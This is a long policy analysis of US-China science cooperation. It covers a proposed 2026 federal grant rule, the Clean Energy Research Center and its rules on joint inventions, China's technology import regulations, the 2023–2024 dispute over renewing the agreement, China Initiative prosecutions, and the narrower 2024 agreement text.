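On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would stop recipients of federal grants from using the money to work with China and a wide range of other countries. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) compares the rule with the Wolf Amendment, which the budget office cited as an example. The rule would cover grants from every agency and include multilateral projects, so adding an author from a third country would no longer avoid the restriction. A political appointee could allow exceptions. If the rule had been in force in the 2000s, American university groups on federal grants would have needed an exception to join Daya Bay.

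Because the rule covers grants, it would affect university researchers, who do much of the published work on how AI models fail, but not CAISI's own staff. Congress blocked the rule in the stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The block expires with the stopgap on December 11. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS, an association of biologists, urges scientists to write to their representatives before then.

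## Clean energy research and the ownership of joint inventions

In November 2009, at the same summit where they agreed to explore joint spaceflight, Presidents Obama and Hu announced a joint research centre for clean energy. Congress ended the spaceflight plan within two years, but the energy centre went ahead, and for about a decade American and Chinese researchers worked on cleaner coal plants, electric cars and energy-efficient buildings. Companies took part because they hoped to sell the results. Unlike θ₁₃, a better battery can be patented and can be very valuable, so the two governments had to settle who would own such inventions, a question they had struggled with since 1979.

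### No patent law, then an annex

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but only in the country that granted it. China had no patent law in January 1979, so nobody could hold a patent there, and the negotiators left the subject to later agreements. China passed a patent law in 1984 that took effect in April 1985, but the two governments did not add the IP annex until 1991. Until then, agencies that expected inventions had to negotiate rights to them in each protocol, or postpone the question as the particle physicists had.

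The annex promised that the two sides would share inventions from joint work, but this is hard to do. An American company may bring a battery design it has already patented, which lawyers call background IP. During the project, engineers may improve the design or invent something new, which is project IP. The partners then need to know who owns the improvements, who may use them in which country, and who pays if another company claims that the original design infringes its patent.

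### How the centre worked

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) consisted of teams of universities, national laboratories and companies, and had no building of its own. Each subject had a lead institution in each country. West Virginia University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, led the work on coal. The other two original subjects were clean vehicles and energy efficiency in buildings. When the governments extended the programme in November 2014, they added a fourth subject, the links between energy and water.

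According to its website, the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center launched with a budget of $150 million over five years, which the two countries planned to split evenly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Protocol for Cooperation on a Clean Energy Research Center* allowed American money to go only to American researchers and Chinese money only to Chinese researchers, unless the governments agreed otherwise for a particular project.

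*U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, found that the Energy Department had committed $47.5 million to the programme by the end of fiscal 2015. Contributions from private participants roughly doubled the American total. By the end of 2015, the programme had supported an estimated 1,124 researchers in the two countries.

CERC also got more attention from senior officials than most work under the agreement. The US energy secretary and the Chinese ministers chaired a steering committee that was supposed to meet every year, and took part in annual reviews of the research. The Joint Commission met much less often.

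### Ownership first, research second

The protocol has its own IP annex, which required participants to agree on a "technology management plan" before a project could start. The plan set out who could use the inventions and where.

The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016), written by lawyers and academics from both countries, explains the terms to scientists. An invention belongs to its inventor or, more often, the inventor's employer. If Americans and Chinese invent something together in a project that both governments fund, they own it jointly. Each side may use and license it at home, and they must agree on rights elsewhere. Background IP stays with its owner, who need not license it. In projects without joint funding, participants from the other country can still get a license to use the results for research,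 but not to use trade secrets.

The plans also committed participants to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences, which leave the owner free to license the same invention to others. American officials told GAO that earlier science agreements with other countries had not included this commitment. The companies wanted it because it would help them sell in both markets.

The two governments endorsed the coal teams' ownership plan 22 months after signing the CERC protocol in November 2009. The coal teams signed their research plan in January 2011 and their ownership plan that August, and the governments endorsed the ownership plan on September 23, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* (2011).

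The second round was much faster. The vehicle teams signed their research plan and their ownership plan for the programme's next five years on the same day, July 1, 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* for that phase. By then they had a text to copy, since the plans for the different subjects were practically identical. Most of the earlier delay seems to have come from writing the first plan, and anyone drafting a protocol on AI evaluation could start from these plans.

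The plans were weaker on enforcement. The guide warned researchers that a plan did not replace a proper contract between the partners. Partners who disagreed had to talk first and then turn to their governments, and a dispute went to binding arbitration only if both governments agreed. Few disputes got that far. In one case that GAO describes, an American participant wanted to license a technology to several Chinese companies, while its Chinese partner wanted to be the only licensee. The American participant said the plan helped it get the non-exclusive deal it wanted without a dispute.

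### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed CERC because *U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*, a chapter in the 2014 annual report of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had called for better measurement of joint research. GAO counted 44 significant research results, 26 patent applications and 15 products by the end of 2015. The products included software that helps buildings save energy. Researchers also developed a sealant that keeps air and moisture out of buildings. The coal teams used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one and found that it could cost much less than they had first estimated.

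It was hard to tell whether this was a good return, because CERC had no targets for any of its 19 key performance measures. Energy Department officials said that CERC was a new kind of programme and that nobody can know beforehand what research will produce. That is a fair point about discoveries, but managers can set targets for how they run a programme. CERC's managers had set one, outside the key measures, that all projects be joint. GAO recommended targets for the second phase, and the department agreed.

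In *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, Lewis (2014) found that the US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) had produced new inventions, but that very few came from Americans and Chinese working together. Many participants told Lewis that the center's intellectual property plan had eased their worries about ownership, though few had tested it. The rule on joint ownership, which had taken so long to negotiate, therefore applied to few inventions in the first years.

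In the first five years, American participants shared background IP with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. The seven companies that discussed this with GAO had their own strategies for protecting IP, and several saw a risk in sharing it with any potential competitor, Chinese or not. Three had further concerns about China, such as whether its courts would protect them. The two vehicle companies among them said they would not share IP in any joint research of this kind.

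The companies were willing to share data from slow and expensive tests. To learn how a battery ages, for example, engineers have to charge and discharge it repeatedly, which can take years. Some of the American and Chinese vehicle teams exchanged their test results, which saved each side months of work. AI developers are likely to guard their models' internal workings at least as closely as these companies guarded their designs, but they might agree to exchange some test results.

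The companies' caution also weakens one of the main criticisms of CERC. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American firms thought the programme had helped China gain its lead in electric vehicles. But CERC can't have contributed much to that lead, because Americans hardly ever shared their existing technology through it and China was spending far more on its car industry outside the programme. The critics have a stronger case when they say that CERC emphasised commercial products without first resolving companies' fears about their IP.

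Energy Department officials told GAO that the trust built through CERC helped make possible the joint climate announcement by Obama and President Xi Jinping in November 2014. It may have helped, but this claim is just as hard to check, and the officials were judging their own programme. An outside review was more measured. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S.-China Clean Coal Work Promising, Can Improve, WRI Says* (2016) reports that the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, found the coal work fruitful but thought its inner workings could improve.

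### The conflict with China's import rules

GAO also reported a legal problem that the plans could not fix. The US Patent and Trademark Office had noticed a "potential discrepancy" between the 1979 agreement and China's Technology Import and Export Administration Regulations, which China issued on December 10, 2001, the day before it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Mark Cohen, a lawyer who worked on China for the patent office, had been raising the problem for years. Cohen (2018), in *Statement of Mark Allen Cohen*, testimony to the same commission that had prompted the GAO review, explains the rules and their history. They covered technology that came into China by trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", so a joint research project could fall under them. The trouble would arise in this order:

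1. An American company licenses its background IP to a Chinese partner for a joint project. Under the import rules, the licence is a technology import contract.
2. The Chinese partner's engineers improve the technology. Article 27 gives an improvement to the party that made it, so it belongs to the Chinese partner.
3. CERC's IP annex gives each side a right to use the project's inventions at home, and the partners may have agreed to share more than that. Article 27 makes no allowance for either.
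4. Another company sues the Chinese partner, claiming that the American technology infringes its patent. Article 24 makes the American supplier liable.
5. The American company points to the agreement. But China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the import rules, while the science ministry negotiated the agreement. Cohen argues on his blog, China IPR, that the rules therefore ranked higher in Chinese law and that the ministry could not have resolved the conflict by itself.

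A Chinese company that licensed technology from another Chinese company did not face these rules. Cohen emphasised this unequal treatment, which later became the basis of the American case at the WTO.

Article 27 favoured whoever made an improvement, Chinese or foreign, so it was less harsh than people often describe. Cohen, for example, has written that technology developed in China had to belong to the Chinese side. CERC's IP annex likewise gives an invention to the side whose people made it. The two texts therefore conflicted less over basic ownership than over what further terms the partners could agree to.

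Lawyers disagreed about how rigid the rule was. Cohen considered it mandatory, but according to the CERC guide, partners could arrange something else if they paid for it. The guide did warn that a clause returning improvements to the original owner might violate Chinese competition law. The Energy Department told GAO that it had dealt with the differences between the two countries' laws when it drafted CERC's annex. Background IP changed hands in only three projects, so the question rarely came up in CERC, although the rules may have been one more reason for companies to keep their technology at home.

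### The 2018 annex and the 2019 revision

Japan had questioned the import rules at the WTO in 2002. The United States did not bring a case until March 23, 2018, when it was also preparing tariffs on Chinese goods. By then the argument over the IP annex was almost two years old.

The two governments signed a new annex in September 2018, not in June as some accounts report. The text published by the U.S. Department of State keeps the familiar principles that each side owns the inventions it makes separately, the two sides jointly own joint inventions, and each has rights at home. It adds that either country's rules on inbound technology licences "shall not impede" the sharing of rights under the annex. This sentence is plainly meant for the Chinese import rules, although it does not name them. A footnote confirms that CERC's protocol comes under the agreement.

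The new sentence protected the division of rights but did not mention liability, so Article 24 still applied. A Chinese court could also have ignored the sentence if Cohen is right that the import rules outranked the agreement.

The annex also has a procedure for inventions that one country's law protects and the other's does not. The governments must begin talks at once, and if they fail to agree within three months, either can end the project. CERC's own annex instead gave all commercial rights worldwide to the side whose law offered protection, unless the two agreed otherwise. That may have looked like an American advantage in 2009, but by 2018 Cohen was testifying that China had improved its protection of software patents while American courts and officials had made them harder to get. Under CERC's wording, the commercial rights to a joint software invention could now go to the Chinese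 side, so the newer procedure would be safer for AI research.

However, the 2018 annex leaves out CERC's best idea, which was to require partners to agree on an ownership plan before starting work. The annex only encourages them to settle ownership early, especially for visiting researchers.

China removed the main obstacle itself in March 2019, when the State Council deleted Article 27 and the part of Article 24 that made the foreign supplier liable. Cohen credits the American WTO case, but the European Union had also filed a complaint and China was in trade talks with Washington, so China faced several pressures to make the change. The WTO panel suspended its work that June at the request of the United States and never ruled.

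### One project before and after the change

Suppose an American company has patented a coating that stops batteries from overheating. It licenses the coating to a Chinese carmaker for a CERC project that both governments fund. Under the contract, the two companies will jointly own any improvement to the coating, and the carmaker will pay for any lawsuits in China. In return, the American company charges a lower fee.

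American and Chinese engineers then jointly invent a sensor that detects when the coating is wearing thin. The carmaker's own engineers find a way to make the coating last longer. Finally, a Chinese chemical company sues the carmaker for infringing its patent on one of the coating's ingredients.

| | In 2017 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | Both own it, and each side may use it at home | The same |
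| The longer-lasting coating | The carmaker probably owns it alone, despite the contract | Both own it, as the contract provides |
| The lawsuit | The American company is liable, despite the contract | The carmaker pays, as the contract provides |
| The coating and the lawsuit, if the contract had covered neither | The carmaker owns the coating and the American company is liable | The same |

In 2017 the American company could still have claimed a right under CERC's annex to use the better coating in the United States. But the annex was an agreement between governments, so the company might have needed American officials to press its claim with the Chinese government.

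The last row of the table matters most for anyone planning joint work. Unless the contract provides otherwise, ordinary Chinese contract law still gives an improvement to the party that made it and makes the supplier of a technology liable for infringement. The 2019 revision therefore helped only partners who wrote their own terms into the contract. The lower fee matters too, because a Chinese court may refuse to enforce a clause that gives the foreign company a share of improvements for nothing.

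### The 400 patents

The best-known figure in the argument over who profited from the agreement is a count of over 400 Chinese patents, which comes from one sentence by the Congressional Research Service. The service writes that American patent officials identified these patents in 2017, that they were tied to projects under the agreement, and that China commercialised them without commercial benefit to the United States. It does not explain how the officials found the patents or which projects they came from. The work was probably part of the effort to revise the IP annex, since the Quincy Institute mentions that the patent office did similar research for that purpose under Obama.

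Even if the count is right, it isn't evidence of theft, because a Chinese patent covers only China, where the agreement entitles the Chinese side to use the results. An American partner with a share in an invention could have applied for a Chinese patent too, but the US government does not actively fund patent protection there, according to the Quincy Institute. The count does suggest that Chinese institutions were much better at turning joint research into products for their own market, and that American agencies took little interest in what happened to the results.

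Without the list, it is harder to tell whether the 400 patents had American co-inventors or came from Chinese teams that had merely taken part in a joint programme, and whether they cover five years or twenty-five. CERC reported only 26 patent applications by the end of 2015, although it was set up to develop technology for the market. Most of the 400 must therefore have come from elsewhere, unless the officials used a broader definition than CERC did. The true number could also be higher, because Cohen points out that China lets inventors keep their names off patents, which makes a link to an American project harder to trace.

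American patents show the opposite pattern. *International Collaboration and Ownership on Patents Issued to Chinese Inventors* (Miller and Toole, 2018), by two economists at the US patent office, covers patents granted in the United States from 2000 to 2016. Chinese organisations owned a share in fewer than 10% of those with both Chinese and American residents among the inventors. Most of these patents had nothing to do with the agreement, and many probably came from American companies with laboratories in China. Chinese and American organisations jointly owned fewer than 1% of the American patents with a Chinese inventor. Companies seem to avoid joint ownership when they can, perhaps because the two countries have different rules on what each owner may do alone. Yet joint ownership is the agreement's default for inventions the two sides make together.

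In June 2024 the House Select Committee on China asked the patent office for data on joint inventions funded under the agreement. The office replied with data on a broader group, all American patents since 2010 that had some US government funding and at least one inventor based in China. Of these 1,020 patents, the health department had funded 356, the Energy Department 175 and the Pentagon 92. The annual number peaked at 99 in 2019 and fell to 61 in 2023, according to The Business Standard's *US government funding yielded hundreds of patents for China-based researchers*, a Reuters report. Nothing in the data showed that the money had come through the agreement, and the patent office did not name individual projects or patents. Seven years after the first count, Congress still had no public list of inventions from joint work. The 2024 text doesn't require the governments to exchange one,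 which is one of the gaps Cohen finds in it.

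## The dispute over renewal, 2023 to 2024

Members of the House Select Committee on China had been trying to end the agreement for a year when they asked for patent data in June 2024. The agreement was due for its usual five-year renewal in August 2023, but the two governments extended it twice, let it lapse, and did not sign a renewal until December 2024. Few people on either side of the debate in Washington knew in detail what agencies had done under the agreement, and much of the dispute was about whether the United States should encourage science with China at all.

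### Two extensions and a lapse

On June 27, 2023, ten House Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging him not to renew the agreement. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the select committee, and Elise Stefanik led the group (Rep. Elise Stefanik's office, 2023). By July the Pentagon had joined a government-wide review of the agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Urged by House Republicans, the Pentagon and other agencies are assessing whether* (2023).

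Two Stanford physicists, Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, learned only about a week before the deadline that the agreement might expire. Kivelson and Michelson (2023) wrote to President Biden in favour of renewal, and within days more than 1,000 academics at American universities had endorsed the letter, including Steven Chu, who was energy secretary when the clean energy centre began. The two physicists sent the letter on August 24, a day after the State Department had said it would seek a six-month extension. The department wanted the extension to get authority to "amend and strengthen the terms", according to a spokesperson quoted in TechNode's *US is seeking a six month extension to tech agreement with China* (2023).

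The agreement expired on August 27, 2023. Officials signed an extension in Beijing four days later, according to a library's catalogue record of the text, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023). In February 2024 they agreed to another six months, VOA reported. The second extension ended on August 27, 2024, so officials must have counted the first from August 27, 2023, which closed the four-day gap on paper.

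Because of that gap, sources disagree about when the agreement lapsed. The State Department confirmed on August 29, 2023 that it had lapsed. More than two weeks later, McKenzie (2023), in *US–China Scientific Collaboration Agreement in Limbo*, could not find out whether officials had extended it. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, still dated the lapse to August 2023, while Chemistry World dated a lapse to February 2024. The long lapse began on August 27, 2024. In October, an official declined to tell The Washington Times (2024) whether the agreement had lapsed or the governments had secretly renewed it.

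On December 12, after hearing that a renewal was imminent, 14 House Republicans asked Blinken to leave the decision to Donald Trump, who would take office on January 20. Moolenaar, Barr and colleagues (2024) called the plan "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration". Officials signed the next day and made the renewal effective from August 27, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). The renewal again left no gap on paper, but agencies had worked for 108 days without a main agreement. Protocols with their own terms could continue. Others expire with the agreement, and officials had to extend those too when they closed an earlier gap in January 2018, as the text from the USC US-China Institute shows.

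### What the opponents argued

The ten House Republicans mainly objected that China would turn any civilian partnership to military ends under its policy of "military-civil fusion", which means removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Their first example was a project that the US weather agency organised with its Chinese counterpart in 2018 to launch balloons carrying instruments to study the atmosphere. A few years later, China used "similar balloon technology" to spy on American military sites. Their second example was the US Department of Agriculture's more than a dozen projects with Chinese partners, including one on analysing satellite and drone images to manage irrigation.

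The lawmakers' general concern was more convincing than their examples. Weather services have launched instrument balloons for decades, and the lawmakers offered no evidence that the joint project had contributed to the surveillance balloon. Image analysis is more plausibly dual-use, but a Chinese military engineer could learn a published method without any joint project.

In September 2024 the select committee's staff produced more serious evidence, reporting that partnerships with American researchers on federal grants had advanced Chinese work on hypersonic and nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors. But most of those partnerships were between universities, which do not need the agreement to work together. The Biden administration maintained that no dual-use technology had reached China through the agreement. Members rejected that claim in *Moolenaar, Colleagues Demand Admin Show Congress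 the Data on Tech Transfer* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). Neither side could prove its case without a full list of projects.

Five Republican senators wrote that renewal "provides top cover" for universities and businesses to keep working with China, and that Washington should send "the opposite signal" (Sen. Todd Young's office, *Young, Colleagues Demand U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Be Revoked*, 2024). Their argument did not depend on finding a leak.

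Opponents also argued that China had gained far more than the United States. In the House debate, Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, quoted Michael Pillsbury's book *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, which argues that Deng Xiaoping's shortcut to growth was to take "what the Americans already had". Barr also cited an estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the American economy $225 billion to $600 billion a year. That estimate isn't specific to the agreement, and much of the theft Barr had in mind was hacking, which doesn't depend on an agreement. The 400 Chinese patents that American officials linked to joint projects in 2017 are more relevant evidence, though nobody has published the list.

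The complaint about withheld data rested on the flu samples and the Wuhan laboratory. China did withhold material in both cases, but the 2019 date given for the Wuhan cutoff is doubtful. That date appears in both a two-page briefing by the Congressional Research Service and a bill that the House passed in 2024. The House Oversight Committee (2026) later cited the briefing for the flu samples, the Wuhan date and the 400 patents, so much of the case in Congress has relied on a few sentences in that briefing.

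The senators also feared that China might use Americans working there as "bargaining chips" for Chinese nationals in American custody. China was running a broad campaign against spying at the time and had stopped some foreigners from leaving. Alexander Gray, a National Security Council official in the first Trump administration, wanted to let the agreement lapse and focus on agreements with allies instead.

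### What the supporters argued

Kivelson and Michelson argued that university research is neither proprietary nor classified, so sharing it gives away no secrets. They relied on President Reagan's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the government should classify research it needs to protect and leave the rest open. They wrote that the United States should renew the agreement "not because China wants to" but because renewal was in the US interest.

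This is a good defence of open physics, but it has little bearing on the agreement, which mainly covers work between government agencies. The directive also assumes that research is either secret or safe to publish, but some AI tests are neither.

Other supporters emphasised how far China had come. Among countries reporting to the OECD, China rose from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second in 2021, behind the United States. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy made the fullest case in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. They argued that American scientists need access to the best work wherever it happens, and that contact also lets the United States see what Chinese laboratories are doing. The Committee of 100 (2023), a group of prominent Chinese Americans, likewise asked Biden for a full five-year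 renewal.

The State Department had a more practical reason. Without the agreement, each agency would have to negotiate its own terms with Beijing. Caroline Wagner, who studies science policy at Ohio State University, told McKenzie that the agreement had also been useful for stating what Americans expect of a partner, such as openness and reproducible results. Wagner did not think a lapse would disrupt existing projects, and noted that many scientists don't know such agreements exist. She expected the harm to come slowly, as Chinese scientists concluded that the United States no longer wanted to work with them.

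So Wagner and the Republican senators agreed that the agreement mattered largely as a signal.

Supporters also argued that the agreement protected Americans doing research in China. The old text was weak on this point, promising only "best efforts" on entry and access, and conditions for foreign researchers worsened while it was in force, particularly after China passed its Data Security Law in 2021. That was a reason to rewrite the agreement, and the 2024 text has stronger wording on researchers' safety.

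### A stricter text

Many people, including Biden's officials, wanted to change the agreement rather than end it. In August 2023 those officials described themselves as "clear-eyed" about the threat from China's technology strategy, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (2023).

The Quincy Institute recommended that a stricter agreement include risk assessments for major projects, training for the scientists who run them, and government money to patent American inventions abroad. But it also wanted the agreement to reflect American priorities in AI and biotechnology, and it listed advances in computer vision, robotics and semiconductors among the benefits of past cooperation. Opponents could have cited the same advances to support their own case. The State Department instead narrowed the agreement's subject matter and left AI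 out.

Roger Pielke, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, wanted the strongest text the two sides could agree on, but thought that having an agreement at all was "much more important than the exact particulars", as The Washington Times (2024) reported after the signing. Pielke saw such agreements as easy diplomacy by design, and said the United States had managed to cooperate on science with the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War.

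### The Chinese government's case

Throughout the dispute, Chinese officials wanted to extend the agreement, but they argued for it in general terms. After the signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the agreement would advance technology and economic development in both countries and help with global problems. Beijing was more pointed in its complaint about American treatment of scientists, especially under the Justice Department's China Initiative.

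China's concessions in the negotiations are more informative. According to Seligsohn and Kennedy, Washington sought all the main changes, including confining the agreement to government work. China had always seen the old agreement as also supporting universities and other institutions, so it gave up something it valued to keep the rest. Xiao He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, nonetheless thought the result reflected a relatively balanced approach by Biden, according to Yicai Global's *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years*. Beijing probably wanted above all to show that official ties still worked, since by 2024 it needed American scientific help far less than it had in 1979.

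### Students and joint papers

The Congressional Research Service compares 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 with a reported 469 American students in China, a ratio of about 265 to one. The imbalance is real, but these figures exaggerate it because China had only just reopened to foreign students after the pandemic. More than 11,000 Americans studied there in the 2018–19 academic year.

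Most Chinese students now come to the United States by applying to universities and getting visas under ordinary immigration law, not through the agreement. They kept coming when it lapsed in 2024, and ending it would not have changed the ratio much. The agreement did help start the exchanges, and Barr cited some 19,000 Chinese students in its first five years. The United States also benefits from these students, many of whom pay tuition, work in American laboratories and stay after their doctorates.

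Supporters of renewal most often cite figures on joint papers. Chinese scientists became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers in 2015, ahead of the British, but the number of joint papers has fallen since 2018. Seligsohn and Kennedy attribute the fall to the China Initiative and worsening relations. The pandemic must have contributed, but it can't explain all of the decline, because China's joint work with the European Union kept growing.

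However, apart from short gaps, the agreement was in force throughout the decline in collaboration. It could not sustain collaboration against other pressures, so renewing it was unlikely to reverse the fall. The figures also weaken the senators' argument, because scientists were already working together less while the government was supposedly giving them "top cover".

The Quincy Institute adds that joint projects often produce better research than either country does alone. That is plausible, but leading scientists find foreign partners more easily, so joint research may be better partly because stronger scientists take part in it.

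### What the China Initiative cases showed

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. Some of its cases did involve these crimes. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

Prosecutors also pursued cases against university scientists, most of them over what the scientists had told the government. The best-known cases had very different outcomes.

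| Scientist | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State University | Hiding Chinese ties while using federal health grants | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison, 2021 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese post from NASA | A judge acquitted Hu in 2021 after a jury could not agree |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Lying about Chinese ties and income | A jury convicted Lieber in 2021; two days in jail and six months' home confinement |
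| Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2022 |
| Feng (Franklin) Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a post at a Chinese university | A jury convicted Tao on four counts in 2022; the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court the last, in July 2024 |

Some scientists deceived the agencies that funded them, and those agencies need honest answers to judge whether a grant is safe. But none of the five was convicted of spying or stealing secrets, and the cases are not evidence that research under the agreement leaked. The case against Hu depended on NASA's ban on working with China, which the university's staff had found hard to interpret.

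The Biden administration closed the programme in February 2022, after critics accused the programme of bias against Asian Americans. A government source told The Washington Times in 2024 that most of the work continues without the name. Seligsohn and Kennedy cite research finding that the loss of contact with China had reduced scientific productivity in many fields, including some unrelated to security. They also cite studies linking the investigations, especially those of scientists of Chinese origin, to lower American scientific output.

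In September 2024 the House voted to revive the initiative. Kivelson and Michelson (2024) wrote to the leaders of both chambers the next month, warning that fear could push talented people "towards our rivals".

### How Congress kept watch

Congress can't vote on the agreement, so it has mostly tried to get information about it. A 2002 law required the State, Defense and Commerce Departments and the CIA to report every two years on how the agreement benefited China, and ordered the State Department to track every protocol. beSpacific published an extract from the report for 2014 and 2015. Running the agreement cost each of eight agencies an average of 11% of the salaries of 90 employees, which, read literally, is about ten full-time salaries per agency.

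Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 2016, just as renewals were becoming difficult. Members therefore received no regular reports on the agreement during the arguments of 2017 and 2018, or in 2023.

Barr and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, tried to restore one. Their bill, printed with the debate on it in the Congressional Record's *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (2024), would have required the secretary of state to notify two committees at least 15 days before any renewal took effect and give them the full text, a justification and a risk assessment. For five years the State Department would also have sent Congress an annual report listing every joint project, and the first report would have gone back to 1979.

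People who disagreed about China supported the bill. Barr called the 1979 opening a "massive, massive mistake", while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to manage the relationship with "shrewd diplomacy, not fear". The committee approved the bill 50 to 0, and the House passed it on September 9, 2024, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

The bill was milder than its supporters later suggested. In their December letter, the 14 Republicans wrote that it would have required any renewal to contain explicit human rights protections and restrictions on dual-use research. Both demands appear only in a non-binding statement of Congress's views. The binding part would have required the secretary of state only to explain how the State Department planned to protect human rights, and neither committee could have blocked a renewal.

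The Senate sent the bill to its Foreign Relations Committee the next day and never voted on it, so it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Republican senators have proposed a version with a 30-day review, according to Alabama Today's *Senators Katie Britt and Pete Ricketts introduce bill to strengthen oversight* and WIBC's *Sen. Young introduces bill to strengthen review process for U.S.-China agreements*. That version does not appear to have become law.

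Advance notice would still have made a difference in December 2024. The State Department had briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee several times, but House members wrote their letter the night before the signing, based on what they had heard. The department did not publish the text until April 2025.

The lack of a list became an issue again in 2026. In April the House Oversight Committee asked whether the State Department tracked agencies' agreements with China, and said that agencies had no duty to report them. The department replied in May that it had a tracking system, but that each agency decides which of its agreements to report. In June the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office to determine how many agreements there have been since 1979 and what they cover. Neither committee letter mentions the 2002 law. According to the Congressional Research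 Service, Congress repealed only the law's reporting requirement, so the State Department may have had a legal duty all along to keep the list the committee was asking for.

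## The 2024 text and its use since

The State Department published the renewed agreement in April 2025, four months after officials signed it. Few people noticed because the two governments were by then in a trade war. Seligsohn and Kennedy reviewed the changes in their CSIS essay and broadly supported the new text. Mark Cohen, the lawyer who had long warned about China's import rules, also reviewed the changes on the blog China IPR and judged the agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than none.

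### What changed

The new agreement covers only work between the two governments in the natural sciences, while the old one was also open to the social sciences and humanities. University physicists and chemists may hardly notice the change, because they never needed the agreement to work with Chinese colleagues. Social scientists could lose more, because their access to China was already more restricted, according to the Congressional Research Service, and supporters of the old agreement valued the protection it gave social scientists.

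An American official described a further limit, saying that the agreement covers only "government-to-government cooperation in basic research on areas of mutual benefit", such as data from earthquake sensors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact* (2024). Basic research usually means work that adds to knowledge without a particular use in view, but the officials' other examples all have practical uses. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* lists tsunami warnings, flu data, air quality monitoring and pest management. Officials seem to mean research that neither side could easily sell or turn into a weapon.

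New wording on researchers' safety responds to American worries about fieldwork in China. One article says that neither government "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" anyone, or stop them from leaving the country, because of work under the agreement. Seligsohn and Kennedy consider this blunt, but "should" is weaker than "shall", which drafters normally use for a binding duty. A government that detains a researcher is also unlikely to admit that it acted arbitrarily. Seligsohn and Kennedy quote the promise of "best efforts" to let people and equipment in and out as part of the same change, but it largely repeats the 1979 text.

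A new annex requires transparency and reciprocity in data. It gives agencies a voluntary way to exchange government data, so an agency that wants particular records still has to negotiate for them.

The new agreement also comes with a stricter approval process in Washington. An agency such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposes a project or data-sharing arrangement with its Chinese counterpart. The State Department reviews the proposal, then other agencies examine it in a White House-led process. Work can begin once they have cleared it. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years* that existing cooperation goes through this review too. China has no say in the process, and a new administration could make it stricter or looser without changing the agreement.

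According to VOA, a breach of the agreed terms starts a dispute procedure, and a termination clause lets officials cancel projects over "bad faith action". Cancellation is a useful threat only while the other side still wants the project. The National Institutes of Health lost this leverage in Wuhan when it stopped funding work there before asking for the laboratory notebooks.

### Cohen's criticisms

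Cohen thinks leaving out the private sector was a mistake, because companies' staff are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. The safety article may help a few of them, since it protects "an individual" taking part in work under the agreement. It could cover a company engineer on an agency's project, but would not cover the same engineer on a business trip.

Cohen raises a more technical complaint about the Chinese version. The English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text renders "regulations" as 规定 (*guīdìng*), which Cohen translates as "enactments". Cohen argues that enactments rank below regulations and do not bind the courts. The Chinese wording could therefore make the agreement's terms on inventions subject to minor rules. The import rules that clashed with the agreement until 2019 were State Council regulations,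 but an official body could use a minor rule to bring back the same terms by a "back door".

The risk looks small. 规定 is a general word for rules, and the State Council sometimes uses it in the titles of its own regulations, so it is vague and does not clearly mean lower-ranking rules. A ministry's rule also cannot override national laws, which now generally let the partners to a technology contract choose their own terms. The English sentence has an ending that the 1979 version lacked, which requires cooperation to be consistent with each side's international obligations. American officials could use this ending to invoke World Trade Organization rules if the old import terms ever returned.

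The lack of any exchange of patent information is a more serious fault. American officials had to work out for themselves which Chinese patents came from joint projects, and their count of more than 400 is still impossible to check. Exchanging yearly lists of patents by project would take little effort and settle much of the argument over who profits. Cohen also regrets that the negotiators left alone a 1986 Chinese rule that requires Chinese scholars abroad, in some circumstances, to tell their embassy about inventions they might patent. An American laboratory could lose control of an invention this way before applying for a patent.

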